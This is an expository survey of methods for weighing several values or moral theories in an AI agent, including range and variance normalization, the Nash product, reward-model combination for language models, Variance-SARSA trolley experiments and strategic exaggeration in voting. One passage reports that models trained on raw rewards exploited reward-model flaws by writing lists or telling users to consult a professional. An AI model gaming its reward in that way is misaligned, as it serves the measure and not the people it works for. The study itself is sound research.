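| Telling all, *a* | 10 | 0 | unlimited | *a*: tell all |

The usual routine already serves the task well, so there is little left to gain and each further unit of task value gets a large weight. In general, the better the baseline is for a value, the more influence that value has. In the last two rows, the baseline is already the best option for one of the values, so that value's possible gain is zero and the formula divides by zero. As the possible gain approaches zero, the value's weight grows without limit and eventually overrides everything else. The agent would then keep doing whatever it does by default, whether that is bluffing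 or telling all.

Trivial values can have this effect too. In the previous section, the agent had a slight liking for short messages, and only *d* involved one. If *d* is also the default, no alternative can satisfy that liking better, so it gets unlimited weight and the agent never departs from its routine.

Measuring gains from a random option amounts to equalizing the gap between the mean and the best option, the rule that Armstrong found appealing. It usually avoids division by zero, because a random option is rarely the best one for any value. But Armstrong points out in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) that "random" is hard to define. If an agent acts by typing, random typing will produce a one-character option much more often than a two-character one. If one option leads to twenty further choices, it could count as one option or as twenty. Random choice also gives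 weight to options that no value would favor. Without *e* (confessing and wrecking the work), r would be 6 instead of 13.2. Counting *e* twice, as in the previous section, would raise r to 20.4, and the agent would tell all.

### The random dictator

Armstrong's replacement baseline is the *random dictator*, which picks one value at random and takes that value's best option. In the example, it bluffs half the time (*c*, the best option for the task) and tells all half the time (*a*, the best option for honesty). Its average scores are 5 for task and 0.5 for honesty, so the possible gains are also 5 and 0.5, and r is 10. At this rate, *a* and *c* both total 10, while partial disclosure totals 13. With two equally weighted values, the two favorites always tie under this rule, so a compromise wins if its total is higher than theirs.

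This baseline doesn't depend on how we label or count the options, but it can depend on how we break ties. *e* is as honest as *a*, so either could count as the honesty value's top option. If we chose *e*, the random dictator's average task score would be 1, r would be 18, and the agent would tell all.

Some people object that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong answers that the random dictator only sets the scale. Suppose each of n values scores its own favorite at 1, the other values' favorites at 0 and a compromise at 0.5. The values all get the same scale, so each favorite totals 1 and the compromise totals n/2. With three or more values, the agent therefore chooses the compromise.

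Division by zero can still occur, but only if every value's chosen favorite is also best for the value being normalized. Armstrong thinks this makes the problem less serious. That value then has unlimited weight, but many options are ideal for it, and the other values can determine which of those is chosen. This is harmless with two values but can lead to a bad choice with three. Suppose options x, y and z score 1, 1 and 0.99 on the first value, 1, 0 and 0.9 on the second, and 0, 1 and 0.9 on the third. The random dictator always picks x or y, which are both ideal for the first value, so that value gets unlimited weight and rules out z, even though z is nearly ideal for all three.

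A bigger problem, which Armstrong raises, is that the rule counts the weights twice, which favors heavily weighted values. Suppose the task has a weight of 2/3 and honesty a weight of 1/3. The random dictator now bluffs two times in three, which gives average scores of 6.67 for task and 0.33 for honesty. The possible gains are 3.33 and 0.67, so the normalization alone makes a unit of honesty worth 5 units of task, down from 10. Applying the weights halves this again, so r is 2.5 and the agent bluffs. If the weights counted only once, r would be 5 and the agent would disclose part of the truth. With two values, the rule squares the ratio of their weights, so 2 to 1 has the effect of 4 to 1, and 9 to 1 has the effect of 81 to 1.

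The same thing happens when several equally weighted values agree. If nine values are identical and a tenth favors something else, the nine together count 81 times as much as the tenth. Armstrong considered some obvious corrections but found that each one makes the result jump suddenly in certain cases. He wasn't sure how much the double counting matters.

A commenter on the post describes another difficulty. Suppose someone sets the scales while she is unsure how large the universe is, and then finds out. If it is larger than she expected, total utilitarianism will take almost all her effort, and if it is smaller, almost none. Armstrong first suggested setting the scales separately for each possible size, but he noted that this would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

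### The Nash product

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for two people negotiating an agreement, sets the scales of all the values together. It starts from a baseline and chooses the option that maximizes the product of the gains over it:

(task − baseline task) × (honesty − baseline honesty).

The rule excludes options that score below the baseline on either value. It doesn't require us to set a scale in advance. If we record honesty in thousandths, every product is 1,000 times as large and the same option ranks first. Adding a constant to every honesty score doesn't change the ranking either, because the baseline shifts by the same amount.

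With the usual routine as the baseline, partial disclosure gains 1 unit of task and 0.5 units of honesty, for a product of 0.5. Bluffing gains 3 units of task and no honesty, for a product of 0. Telling all would lose 7 units of task, which rules it out. Partial disclosure therefore wins if the agent must pick a single option.

Lotteries allow a higher product. If the agent chooses *b* with probability p and *c* otherwise, the expected gains are 3 − 2p for task and 0.5p for honesty. Their product is

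0.5p × (3 − 2p) = 1.5p − p²,

which is highest when p = 3/4. The agent should disclose part of the truth with a probability of 3/4 and bluff with a probability of 1/4, for expected gains of 1.5 and 0.375.

This solution implies an exchange rate. Near the best point, a small change raises the product if its proportional gain in one value is larger than its proportional loss in the other. So 1.5 units of task count the same as 0.375 units of honesty, and r is 1.5/0.375 = 4. At this rate, *b* and *c* have equal totals, so the agent can mix them, but the sum alone doesn't determine how often to choose each.

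The Nash product removes the arbitrary choice of unit, but the choice of baseline is also arbitrary and still has a large effect. If the baseline is a random option, the best lottery gives about a 71% chance of telling part of the truth and otherwise tells all of it, and r is 16. If the baseline is telling all, no option can score higher on honesty and none is allowed to score lower, so the agent must tell all.

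A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* considered a similar rule that seems to need no baseline. It divides each value by the gap between its score for its best option and its score for the chosen option, then checks whether the chosen option is best at the resulting scales. The commenter later noticed that this works in the wrong direction, because a value that does better gets more weight. In the example, bluffing leaves the task with no gap, so the task gets unlimited weight and bluffing is best. Telling all leaves the other value with no gap, so telling all is best when the agent chooses it. Partial disclosure leaves gaps of 2 and 0.5, so r is 4, and at that rate partial disclosure is also a best option. The rule therefore accepts all three choices. The Nash product avoids this problem because a value's weight falls as its gain grows.

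### Centering rewards on a baseline response

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of using baselines to combine rewards for language models. The paper starts with *reward models*, which learn to score responses from people's comparisons of pairs. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding a constant to every reward for the same question changes none of the predictions, so only differences in reward between responses to that question are meaningful.

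Wang and colleagues chose a reference response for each question and replaced the reward R with

log σ(R − reward of the reference response).

This is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. To combine several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they added these logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments of the different properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every property.

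In one of their examples, one response beats the references for two properties with a probability of 0.9 each, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed sum favors the balanced response.

Subtracting the reference reward does nothing on its own, for the same reason that adding 100 to every honesty score didn't change the agent's choices in the example. Wang and colleagues found that subtraction alone left performance the same, and that using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each question made it worse. The reference matters only in combination with the log-sigmoid, because it determines where the curve starts to flatten. An extra unit of reward adds almost a full unit to the transformed reward well below the reference, and almost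 nothing well above it. The exact rate is 1 minus the probability of beating the reference, which in the example is 0.55 for the property at 0.45 and 0.01 for the one at 0.99, a ratio of 55 to 1. As with the Nash product, improving a property that already scores well counts for less.

The reference therefore works like a weight. A lower reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness easier to satisfy and shifts the emphasis to harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. When they trained for helpfulness alone, they used about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. When they combined the two rewards, they set the helpfulness reference somewhat above the median, because the best sum of the raw rewards had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. They thought these choices could probably be improved.

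They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced more successes, both when they trained the model and when they only picked the best of several sampled responses. Part of the advantage in training came from the model exploiting flaws in the reward models less. In tests with a single reward, models trained on raw rewards increasingly wrote lists or told users to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both. The result therefore supports the curve and the reference together, but doesn't show that the reference set the right exchange rate.

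The method also relies on the reward models' existing scale. A one-unit difference in reward corresponds to fixed odds that people will prefer one response to the other, so doubling the rewards would change the predicted odds. That unit reflects how consistently people choose, and they may be very consistent about something that matters little. Later methods such as MO-GRPO don't rely on the original unit, because they take both the baseline and the scale from the model's own responses.

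## Over which options should the spread be measured?

A range, mean or variance has to be computed over some list of options, which so far has mostly been the five in front of the agent. *Narrow* normalization sets the scales separately for each decision, using only the options in that decision, while *broad* normalization sets them once, using every option the agent might ever face. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's principle is narrow, and so is MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward within a single group of responses.

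### Choosing in a circle

When a decision has only two options, every narrow method makes the gap between them the same size for every value, so the result depends only on the total weight of the values favoring each option. If an agent has two equally weighted values that disagree, the result is always a tie. With three or more values, the result is a weighted majority vote, which can produce cycles across pairwise choices, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

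The proofs attached to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* include an example with three moral theories:

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, the person chooses B, which R and T favor with a combined credence of 0.7. Between B and C, she chooses C, which R and S favor, also with a combined credence of 0.7. Between C and A, she chooses A, which S and T favor with a combined credence of 0.6. She therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. If she started with A and paid a small fee for each swap, she would end up with A again but have less money.

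A broad method avoids the circle. Each theory gives the three options scores of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so if the options are equally likely to come up, the theories are already on the same scale. The expected values are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so she prefers C to B and B to A in every decision. A narrow method also selects C when all three options are available. But if B then drops out, she switches from C to A, even though she wasn't going to choose B.

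MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count such cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to the problem already noted for Lockhart's principle, that a narrow method gives all theories the same stakes in every decision, even though a lie may matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kantianism.

The agent in the example has this problem if it also makes more routine decisions. Suppose it can round a figure in a report, which scores 4 on task and 0.9 on honesty, or look up the exact figure, which scores 0 on task and 1 on honesty. A narrow method makes the honesty gap of 0.1 equal to the task gap of 4, so r is 40 and the two options tie. In the original decision, narrow variance normalization gave an r of 14.8. The agent would give up far more task value for a unit of honesty when deciding whether to round a figure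 than when deciding whether to bluff.

### Averaging over possible decisions

MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to make the *expected* range or variance the same for every theory. For the variance, this means equalizing

Σ (probability of facing a decision) × (variance of the utilities in that decision).

In the rounding decision, the variance is 4 for task and 0.0025 for honesty. The exchange rate then depends on how often the agent expects each kind of decision:

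| Probability of the five-option decision | Average task variance | Average honesty variance | r | Choice among the five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.84 | 0.200 | 14.8 | *b*: disclose part |
| 1/2 | 23.92 | 0.101 | 15.4 | *b*: disclose part |
| 1/10 | 7.98 | 0.022 | 18.9 | *a*: tell all |

Now r is the same in both decisions, and the agent always rounds the figure, because 0.1 units of honesty count for less than 4 units of task utility. But its choice among the original five options depends on how common the rounding decisions are. Task utility varies much more than honesty in those decisions, so the more common they are, the less each unit of task utility counts.

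Another way to define a broad method is to put all conceivable options into one list, as Andrew Sepielli has suggested. But on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on the alternatives. Saving one person may be admirable when the alternative is to do nothing, and wrong when saving two would be just as easy. Averaging over whole decisions keeps each option together with its alternatives.

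Broad methods are hard to apply because a person would need at least a rough idea of where an option falls in the distribution of choiceworthiness over every decision she might face, and she often has none. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this. They aim to describe which choice is correct, and treat finding a usable procedure as a separate question. Someone building an agent also needs a usable procedure.

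### When the probabilities change

If the scales depend on the agent's current expectations about its future decisions, they will change as it learns. Suppose the agent at first thinks the two kinds of decision are equally likely. Then r is 15.4, and it plans to disclose part of the truth if it faces the five options. After a long run of rounding decisions, it lowers the probability of the five-option decision to 1/10, which raises r to 18.9. When that decision comes, it discloses the whole truth. At the original exchange rate, this is worse than partial disclosure by about 0.3 units of task, so the agent would have had a reason at the start to bind itself to its first plan.

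MacAskill and his co-authors avoid conflicts of this kind by using the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about the world. Because these probabilities never change, the scales don't change either. On one view of probability, this prior is just a psychological fact about her, while on another there are facts about what it ought to be. MacAskill and his co-authors don't choose between these views, and say only that she must have such a prior.

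If a fixed prior gives the two kinds of decision equal probability but nine out of ten decisions turn out to be about rounding, the two values won't have equal variance over the decisions the agent actually makes. The comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* about the size of the universe describes an extreme case of this. Updating the scales would restore equal influence but bring back the conflict between earlier and later plans. That is easier to justify if the purpose of normalization is to share influence. If the purpose is to measure how theories really compare, learning which decisions are common shouldn't change the result.

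### Options that nobody chooses

Whichever decisions we include, options that the agent would never take can still determine what it does. The table shows how this works in the original decision:

| Options counted | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| All five | r = 18, tell all | r = 14.8, disclose part |
| *e* left out | r = 10, disclose part | r = 9.1, disclose part |
| *e* counted twice | r = 18, tell all | r = 16.5, tell all |
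| *d* and *e* left out | r = 10, disclose part | r = 10.6, disclose part |

Leaving *e* (confessing and wrecking the work) off the list changes the choice under equal ranges. Listing it more than once changes the choice under equal variances, as an earlier section showed. The range depends on whether an extreme option is on the list, while the variance also depends on how often it appears, so the two rules are vulnerable to different mistakes in drawing up the list.

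Someone who controls the list of options could exploit this. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* objects to rules that can be rigged with impossible outcomes. Adding such outcomes weakens a theory if it rates them as extremely good or bad while its rival rates them as close to neutral. In the example, an impossible option scoring −100 on task and 0.5 on honesty would raise r under equal ranges from 18 to 110.

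Counting only outcomes that can happen is the obvious answer, but the commenter also sees an argument against it. An agent that doesn't yet know what is possible needs a single exchange rate between its values to make plans. If that rate changes when an outcome turns out to be impossible, the agent may end up with a plan that is worse by every value than another it could have made. Gustafsson's case of going up or down has the same structure.

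### Armstrong's tests

The five rules that Armstrong compared in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* differ on three formal properties:

- **Reversed preferences:** multiplying a value's utilities by −1 should leave its scale the same.
- **Copied options:** if every value gives two options the same score, deleting one of them should change nothing.
- **Irrelevant distinctions:** if no value distinguishes between two possible situations, treating them as one should change nothing.

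| Quantity made equal | Reversed preferences | Copied options | Irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | passes | passes | passes |
| Best option minus mean | fails | fails | passes |
| Mean minus worst option | fails | fails | passes |
| Variance | passes | fails | fails |
| Mean absolute difference | passes | fails | fails |

Reversing a value's preferences swaps its best and worst options, so the range stays the same. Copying an option can change the other four quantities but not the range.

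In the third test, Armstrong applies each rule to *policies*, plans that specify what to do in every situation that might arise. Suppose the agent has an even chance of facing the five-option decision or the rounding decision, and will find out which before it acts. There are 5 × 2 = 10 policies. If we treat them as equally likely, equalizing the variance of their expected utilities gives an r of 15.4, and the agent would disclose part of the truth.

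Now suppose the request that leads to the five-option decision could be written in black, blue or red ink, with equal probability. No value depends on the color, but a policy can specify a different response for each, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 250 policies. Most of them mix good and bad responses, which brings their expected utilities closer together. The five-option decision now contributes a third as much to each variance as before, while the rounding decision contributes the same amount. Adding the ink colors therefore raises r to 16.4, and the agent tells all as a result.

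With equal ranges, r is 20 whether or not the ink can vary. For each value, the best policy gives the best response to every color and the worst policy gives the worst, so the extra policies never extend the range. If the five-option decision were the only possibility, r would also stay the same with equal variances, since every value's variance would shrink by the same factor.

Variance fails the third test when we compute a single variance over entire policies. Armstrong regards this as a serious problem, because an agent that fails the test can't safely ignore irrelevant details. The method that MacAskill and his co-authors prefer avoids the failure by taking the variance within each decision and then averaging. Three versions of a decision with a probability of 1/6 each then count exactly as much as one version with a probability of 1/2, so the ink has no effect. Copied options remain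 a problem for this method unless we give the copies smaller weights.

Range does best in the table because it depends only on the two extremes, but that also makes it fragile in a way the table doesn't show. Leaving out *e* still changes the agent's choice. Armstrong notes that no method of this kind is fully independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one value dictate every choice. The extremes are also hard to find in practice. A commenter on the post points out that an agent usually can't list all its policies, and suggests that variance is probably best if we have to work from a sample. A moderate sample usually gives a fair estimate of the variance but can easily miss the best and worst options.

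### Variance over the states an agent visits

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes many small actions, each of which affects the choices it will have later. Earlier work on equal variance had not said which variance to equalize in this setting. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) propose averaging the variance over the states that the agent visits.

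Each moral theory i gives every step a choiceworthiness Wᵢ, which takes the place of a reward. The agent learns a function Qᵢ(s, a) for each theory. This is the total choiceworthiness, according to theory i, that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. If there are k possible actions and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions in state s, the theory's variance is

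σᵢ² = average over visited states of [(1/k) × Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where the sum is over the actions. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and the sum is over the theories. The constant ε is one millionth, and prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent everywhere.

This is a broad method, because the denominator is the same in every state. A theory has more effect in states where its Q-values differ more. States are weighted by how often they are visited, which replaces the prior over decisions used above.

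Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from an election in which every theory has the same voting budget for a whole episode. A vote of size v uses v² of the budget, and a theory's votes must be a rescaled version of its Q-values. If each theory uses its entire budget, its Q-values are divided by the square root of their average variance. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, although in practice the votes would affect it.

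To learn the Q-values, the method uses the action that the agent really takes next. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′, where the agent takes action a′. Training then moves Qᵢ(s, a) toward

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ × Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The discount factor γᵢ can reduce the weight of later steps, but it was 1 in the experiments. This kind of update is called SARSA, for state, action, reward, state, action, so Ecoffet and Lehman call their algorithm *Variance-SARSA*. Q-learning would replace Qᵢ(s′, a′) with the highest Qᵢ available in s′, which assumes that the agent will take the action theory i ranks highest at the next step.

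In one experiment, the agent could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but only after lying to a guard who was protecting him. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push. The utilitarian Q-values for lying were calculated as if the agent would go on to push, but the other theory then blocked the push, so the lie helped nobody. With Variance-SARSA this almost never happened, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the rare exceptions to unstable training.

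### Trolleys on a grid

The other experiments were also versions of the trolley problem, set in small grid worlds with two hand-written theories. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each version once and varied the agent's credences, so the results illustrate how the methods behave rather than how well they would work at scale.

In the basic version, a trolley is heading for X people, where X is a random number from 1 to 10. The agent can divert it onto a track with one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

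When Ecoffet and Lehman added the raw scores, multiplying the deontological scores by ten changed the agent's choices. Variance-SARSA produced the same behavior with or without the multiplication.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested *Nash voting*, which is different from the Nash product described earlier. It trains a separate neural network for each theory. The networks get equal budgets for each episode and spend them on votes for or against particular actions, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no network could do better by changing only its own strategy. In slides for the conference where they presented the work, Lehman and Ecoffet summarized the comparison as follows:

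| Method | Sensitive to stakes | Able to compromise | Unaffected by irrelevant options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | no | no | yes |
| Variance-SARSA | yes | yes | no |

In the basic version, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, whether there were two people on the track or ten. Each network used its whole voting budget on its favorite action because there was no later decision to save votes for. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, the networks saved some votes if little was at stake in the first, which made the method somewhat sensitive to stakes.

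Variance-SARSA diverted the trolley more readily as X grew. Treating the problem as a single choice between two options shows why. The variance, averaged over the values of X, is 6.75 for the utilitarian theory and 0.25 for the deontological one, so with equal credences the agent should divert if X is above about 6.2. A narrow method would have rescaled the theories separately for each X and followed the higher credence every time, as Nash voting did.

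The test of compromise had three options. Pushing the large man scored −1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the deontological one, diverting the trolley toward two people scored −2 and −1, and doing nothing scored −X and 0. Diverting is a reasonable second choice for both theories when X is large. Variance-SARSA chose it when the credences were fairly close, while Nash voting almost always pushed the man or did nothing. Nash voting compromised occasionally if the networks were trained without information about which theory they were competing against, which suggests that tactical voting partly explains why it rarely compromised otherwise.

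### The doomsday option

Variance-SARSA did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem. This action harms a huge number of people and scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never took this action, whatever its credences, but having it available made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

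This happened because the new action increases the utilitarian variance much more than the deontological variance. In the simplified single choice, the ratio of the two standard deviations rises from about 5 to about 31, so each person on the track counts for much less. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needs to divert rises from 37% to 78%. Normalizing by range instead would give nearly the same result, since the ranges are about 300 and 10. Nash voting was unaffected because its networks did not have to use votes against an action that neither would support.

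Both theories rate doomsday as the worst option, so we could delete it before computing the variances. Deleting *d* and *e* had a similar effect in the table above, where both rules then chose partial disclosure. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if a third theory with even a tiny credence favored doomsday, the option would have to go back on the list. It would then distort the choice between the other two theories as much as before. They suggest that counting only the actions the current policy takes might help, but they didn't test this.

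Letting the policy determine the list is also a problem because the policy itself depends on the scales. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case in which Variance-SARSA never converges. Two theories with equal credence rank the two options in a first choice oppositely, each with a gap of 100 between them. Taking the option ranked higher by the second theory leads to a state where the options differ more in value under that theory, so its average variance is 1,300, compared with 1,252 for the first. A higher variance means a smaller scale, so the agent switches to the option ranked higher by the first theory. That option leads to a mirror-image state, where the options differ more under the first theory, and the agent switches back. Tossing a coin at the first choice would be stable, but Variance-SARSA can't learn to do that. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a variant that might, and report that the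 original algorithm did reach stable variances in their experiments.

### Later work

Several later papers cite these experiments but approach the problem differently. *MORAL* (2022) uses people's preferences between pairs to learn how to combine several reward functions, so the exchange rate comes from evidence about what people want rather than from the spread of the rewards. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined the outputs of models based on three ethical theories by maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The results agreed to some extent with commonsense morality and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

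In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) reject normalization in cases where it would make a difference. They imagine a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it is almost certain of favors the left. If the two theories' scores were first rescaled to have equal variance, the robot would go left.

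Szabo and colleagues assume that the two theories already share a scale, so the difference in magnitude can't be "normalised away", and they change how the scores are averaged instead. One proposal drops the most extreme scores before taking the mean, and another ranks the options by their credence-weighted median. They prove that the median never lets a theory with low credence dominate. But when there are only two theories, the median follows the one with more than half the credence, however little is at stake for it, so it is insensitive to stakes in the same way as Nash voting.

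Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust the agent's credences in moral theories and leave open how the theories get their numbers. In their example, a robot can save a patient or a store of insulin that many others may need. It has too little time to predict the effects of saving the insulin, so its credence in utilitarianism should be lower when it evaluates that option. Adjusting credences separately for each option can lead the agent to pass over an option that every theory ranks higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it needn't be a fault.

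According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), researchers who use reinforcement learning to build moral agents typically overlook work in moral philosophy. The standard approach is to let people train the agent or give feedback on its behavior. The exchange rates between values then depend on that feedback, and usually no one has chosen a rule for setting them.

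## Can a value gain influence by exaggerating?

Normalization cancels the effect of multiplying all of a value's scores by ten, but changing the scores relative to one another can still change the agent's choice. A tactical voter does this when she gives scores that don't match her real preferences to get a result she actually prefers.

Equal ranges make it easy for a value to gain influence by exaggerating. With the true scores, r is 18 and the agent tells all (*a*), which is worth 0 to the task. Suppose the task column instead lists *a* at −8, as if telling all were as bad for the task as confessing and wrecking the work (*e*). The range depends only on the best and worst task scores, which are still 10 and −8, so r stays at 18 and the false score isn't penalized. The total for *a* falls from 18 to 10, while partial disclosure (*b*) stays at 17. The agent now chooses *b*, which is truly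 worth 8 to the task.

Voters can also exaggerate in range voting. Smith (2005) proves in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* that in large elections, an all-or-nothing ballot, which gives some candidates the top score and the rest the bottom score, is usually the best one or very close to it. If everyone votes like this, range voting becomes approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate.

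The honesty column can be exaggerated too. If it has *b* at 0 instead of 0.5, while the task column still has −8 for *a*, the total for *b* drops to 8. The compromise, *b*, then loses to *a*, *c* and *e*, which tie at 10, and one of those three ruins the work.

### Exaggerating under equal variance

Equal variance penalizes the first of these tricks. Listing *a* at −8 spreads out the task scores and raises r from 14.8 to 18.0, so each point of task score counts for less. In this case the agent chooses *b* either way.

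A different false column does work. Suppose the task column keeps 10 for bluffing (*c*) and lists everything else at −8. Its standard deviation is 7.2, which makes r 16.1. The totals are 8.1 for *a* and *e*, about 0 for *b*, −8 for *d* and 10 for *c*, so the agent bluffs. The honesty column can be distorted in the same way, by listing *a* at 1 and everything else at 0:

| Task column | Honesty column | Agent's choice | True task score | True honesty score |
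|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | *b* | 8 | 0.5 |
| only *c* high | true | *c* | 10 | 0 |
| true | only *a* high | *a* | 0 | 1 |
| only *c* high | only *a* high | *a* and *c* tie | 5 on average | 0.5 on average |

Each distortion benefits the value whose scores are distorted if the other value's scores stay true. If both sets of scores are distorted and a coin toss breaks the tie, the outcome is worse for the task value than it would have been with true scores, and no better for the honesty value.

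### When true scores are the best scores

The false task column succeeded because we designed it knowing the honesty scores. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed in 2013 that equal variance resists this kind of distortion when the designer lacks such knowledge. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the condition as a utility function not "knowing" what the others will be, though Stuart Armstrong says there that he doesn't fully understand the result.

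The voting-power argument for equal variance helps to explain it. Keep that argument's assumptions, a small weight and an equal chance of a close contest between any two options, but let the scores that enter the sum, v, differ from the value's true scores, u. The chance that v tips the choice from B to A is proportional to v(A) − v(B), and the true gain if it does is u(A) − u(B). Adding up the products over all pairs of options gives an expected gain proportional to

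Cov(u, v) = Corr(u, v) × (standard deviation of u) × (standard deviation of v).

Equal variance fixes the last factor and the true scores fix the one before it, so only the correlation can vary. It reaches its maximum of 1 when v differs from u only in scale and an added constant. The column that listed everything except *c* at −8 has a correlation of 0.50 with the true task scores. Using this column without knowing the honesty column would halve the task's expected gain.

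Equal range does not fix the standard deviation of v. If v has to lie between 0 and 1, the covariance is highest when every option above the mean of u gets 1 and every option below it gets 0. In the task, *b*, *c* and *d* would get 1, and *a* and *e* would get 0. The expected gain is then about a fifth higher than with the true scores. Sophie's absolutism had so much influence because its scores had this two-level shape. Under equal range, even a voter who knows nothing about the others can therefore expect to gain by exaggerating.

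The result for equal variance depends on each of its assumptions, including that the value has a small weight. A heavily weighted value can change the outcome by a large margin, so its best scores depend on more than the chance of tipping a close contest. An agent with two or three values is like a very small election, where even the advice to exaggerate under range voting can fail. In one of Smith's examples, a voter values three candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. She knows one other ballot, and a third is random. Giving the middle candidate an honest 0.83 yields an expected utility of 0.844, compared with about 0.835 for a score of 1 and 0.836 for a score of 0. The best score Smith found was an intermediate but dishonest 0.58, with an expected utility of 0.851.

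Another assumption, as AI alignment researcher Abram Demski states it, is that everyone shares the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. This fits the calculation above. If some options are more likely to be in contention than others, true scores are still best as long as the variance weights the options by those chances. A voter whose beliefs differ from the weights can expect to gain by distorting her scores.

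Cotton-Barratt's result offers weaker protection than full strategy-proofness, which voting theorists would ideally like and which means that no voter would gain by lying even if she knew every other ballot. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) defines the relaxed kind that his result provides, where no voter expects to gain by lying as long as her beliefs about the other voters belong to a specified set.

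Normalization can't fully prevent a value from gaining influence by exaggerating. According to *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021), once there are three or more options, voting generally can't be truthful, symmetric and efficient at once, even if voters report how strong their preferences are. Scaling that keeps voters truthful has to depend on which outcome is being considered, and scaling by range or variance doesn't. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also notes that every efficient normalization can be manipulated by lying unless it makes one value a dictator.

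Letting the random dictator make the decision, instead of only setting the scale, removes the reason to exaggerate, because entering a value's true favorite is then always best for that value. But this method ignores how strong the preferences are, so the agent in the example would never choose partial disclosure.

### Jameson Quinn's doubts

Demski initially favored equal variance because it resists misreporting, but reports that Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, warned against it. Quinn first objected that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs about the result. Quinn also said that *quadratic voting* encourages especially bad strategies. In quadratic voting, casting n votes for an option uses up n² of a voter's fixed budget, which limits the sum of the squares, much as equal variance does.

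*voting like mechanisms which address size of preferences* explains part of the problem. In quadratic voting, a vote is useful only if it might change the result, so people should buy votes in proportion to how much they care multiplied by the chance of making a difference. Supporters of quadratic voting hope that people will buy them in proportion to how much they care alone. Smith works out the extreme case, a large election with published polls and ballots whose squared scores must add up to 1. The best ballot gives 0.71 to the preferred frontrunner, −0.71 to the other frontrunner and 0 to everyone else.

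Such a ballot can go badly wrong when it rests on a mistaken prediction of which options are in contention. Suppose the task column is filled in on the belief that the contest is between *a* and *c*, with a positive score for *c*, an equal negative score for *a* and 0 for the rest. After equalizing the variances, the totals are −0.46 for *a*, 0 for *b*, 0.46 for *c*, −1.12 for *d* and 1.12 for *e*. The agent therefore chooses *e*, confessing and wrecking the work. This is the worst option for the task, and it wins because the task column gave it 0 instead of a negative score.

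In an election, mistaken beliefs like this can also sustain themselves. *voting like mechanisms which address size of preferences* describes a legislature choosing a prime minister. Two newcomers, both worse for everyone than the usual party leaders, attract so much attention that people expect one of them to win. Nobody wants to waste votes on the better candidates, so members use their votes to keep out whichever newcomer they fear more, and the other newcomer wins, as expected.

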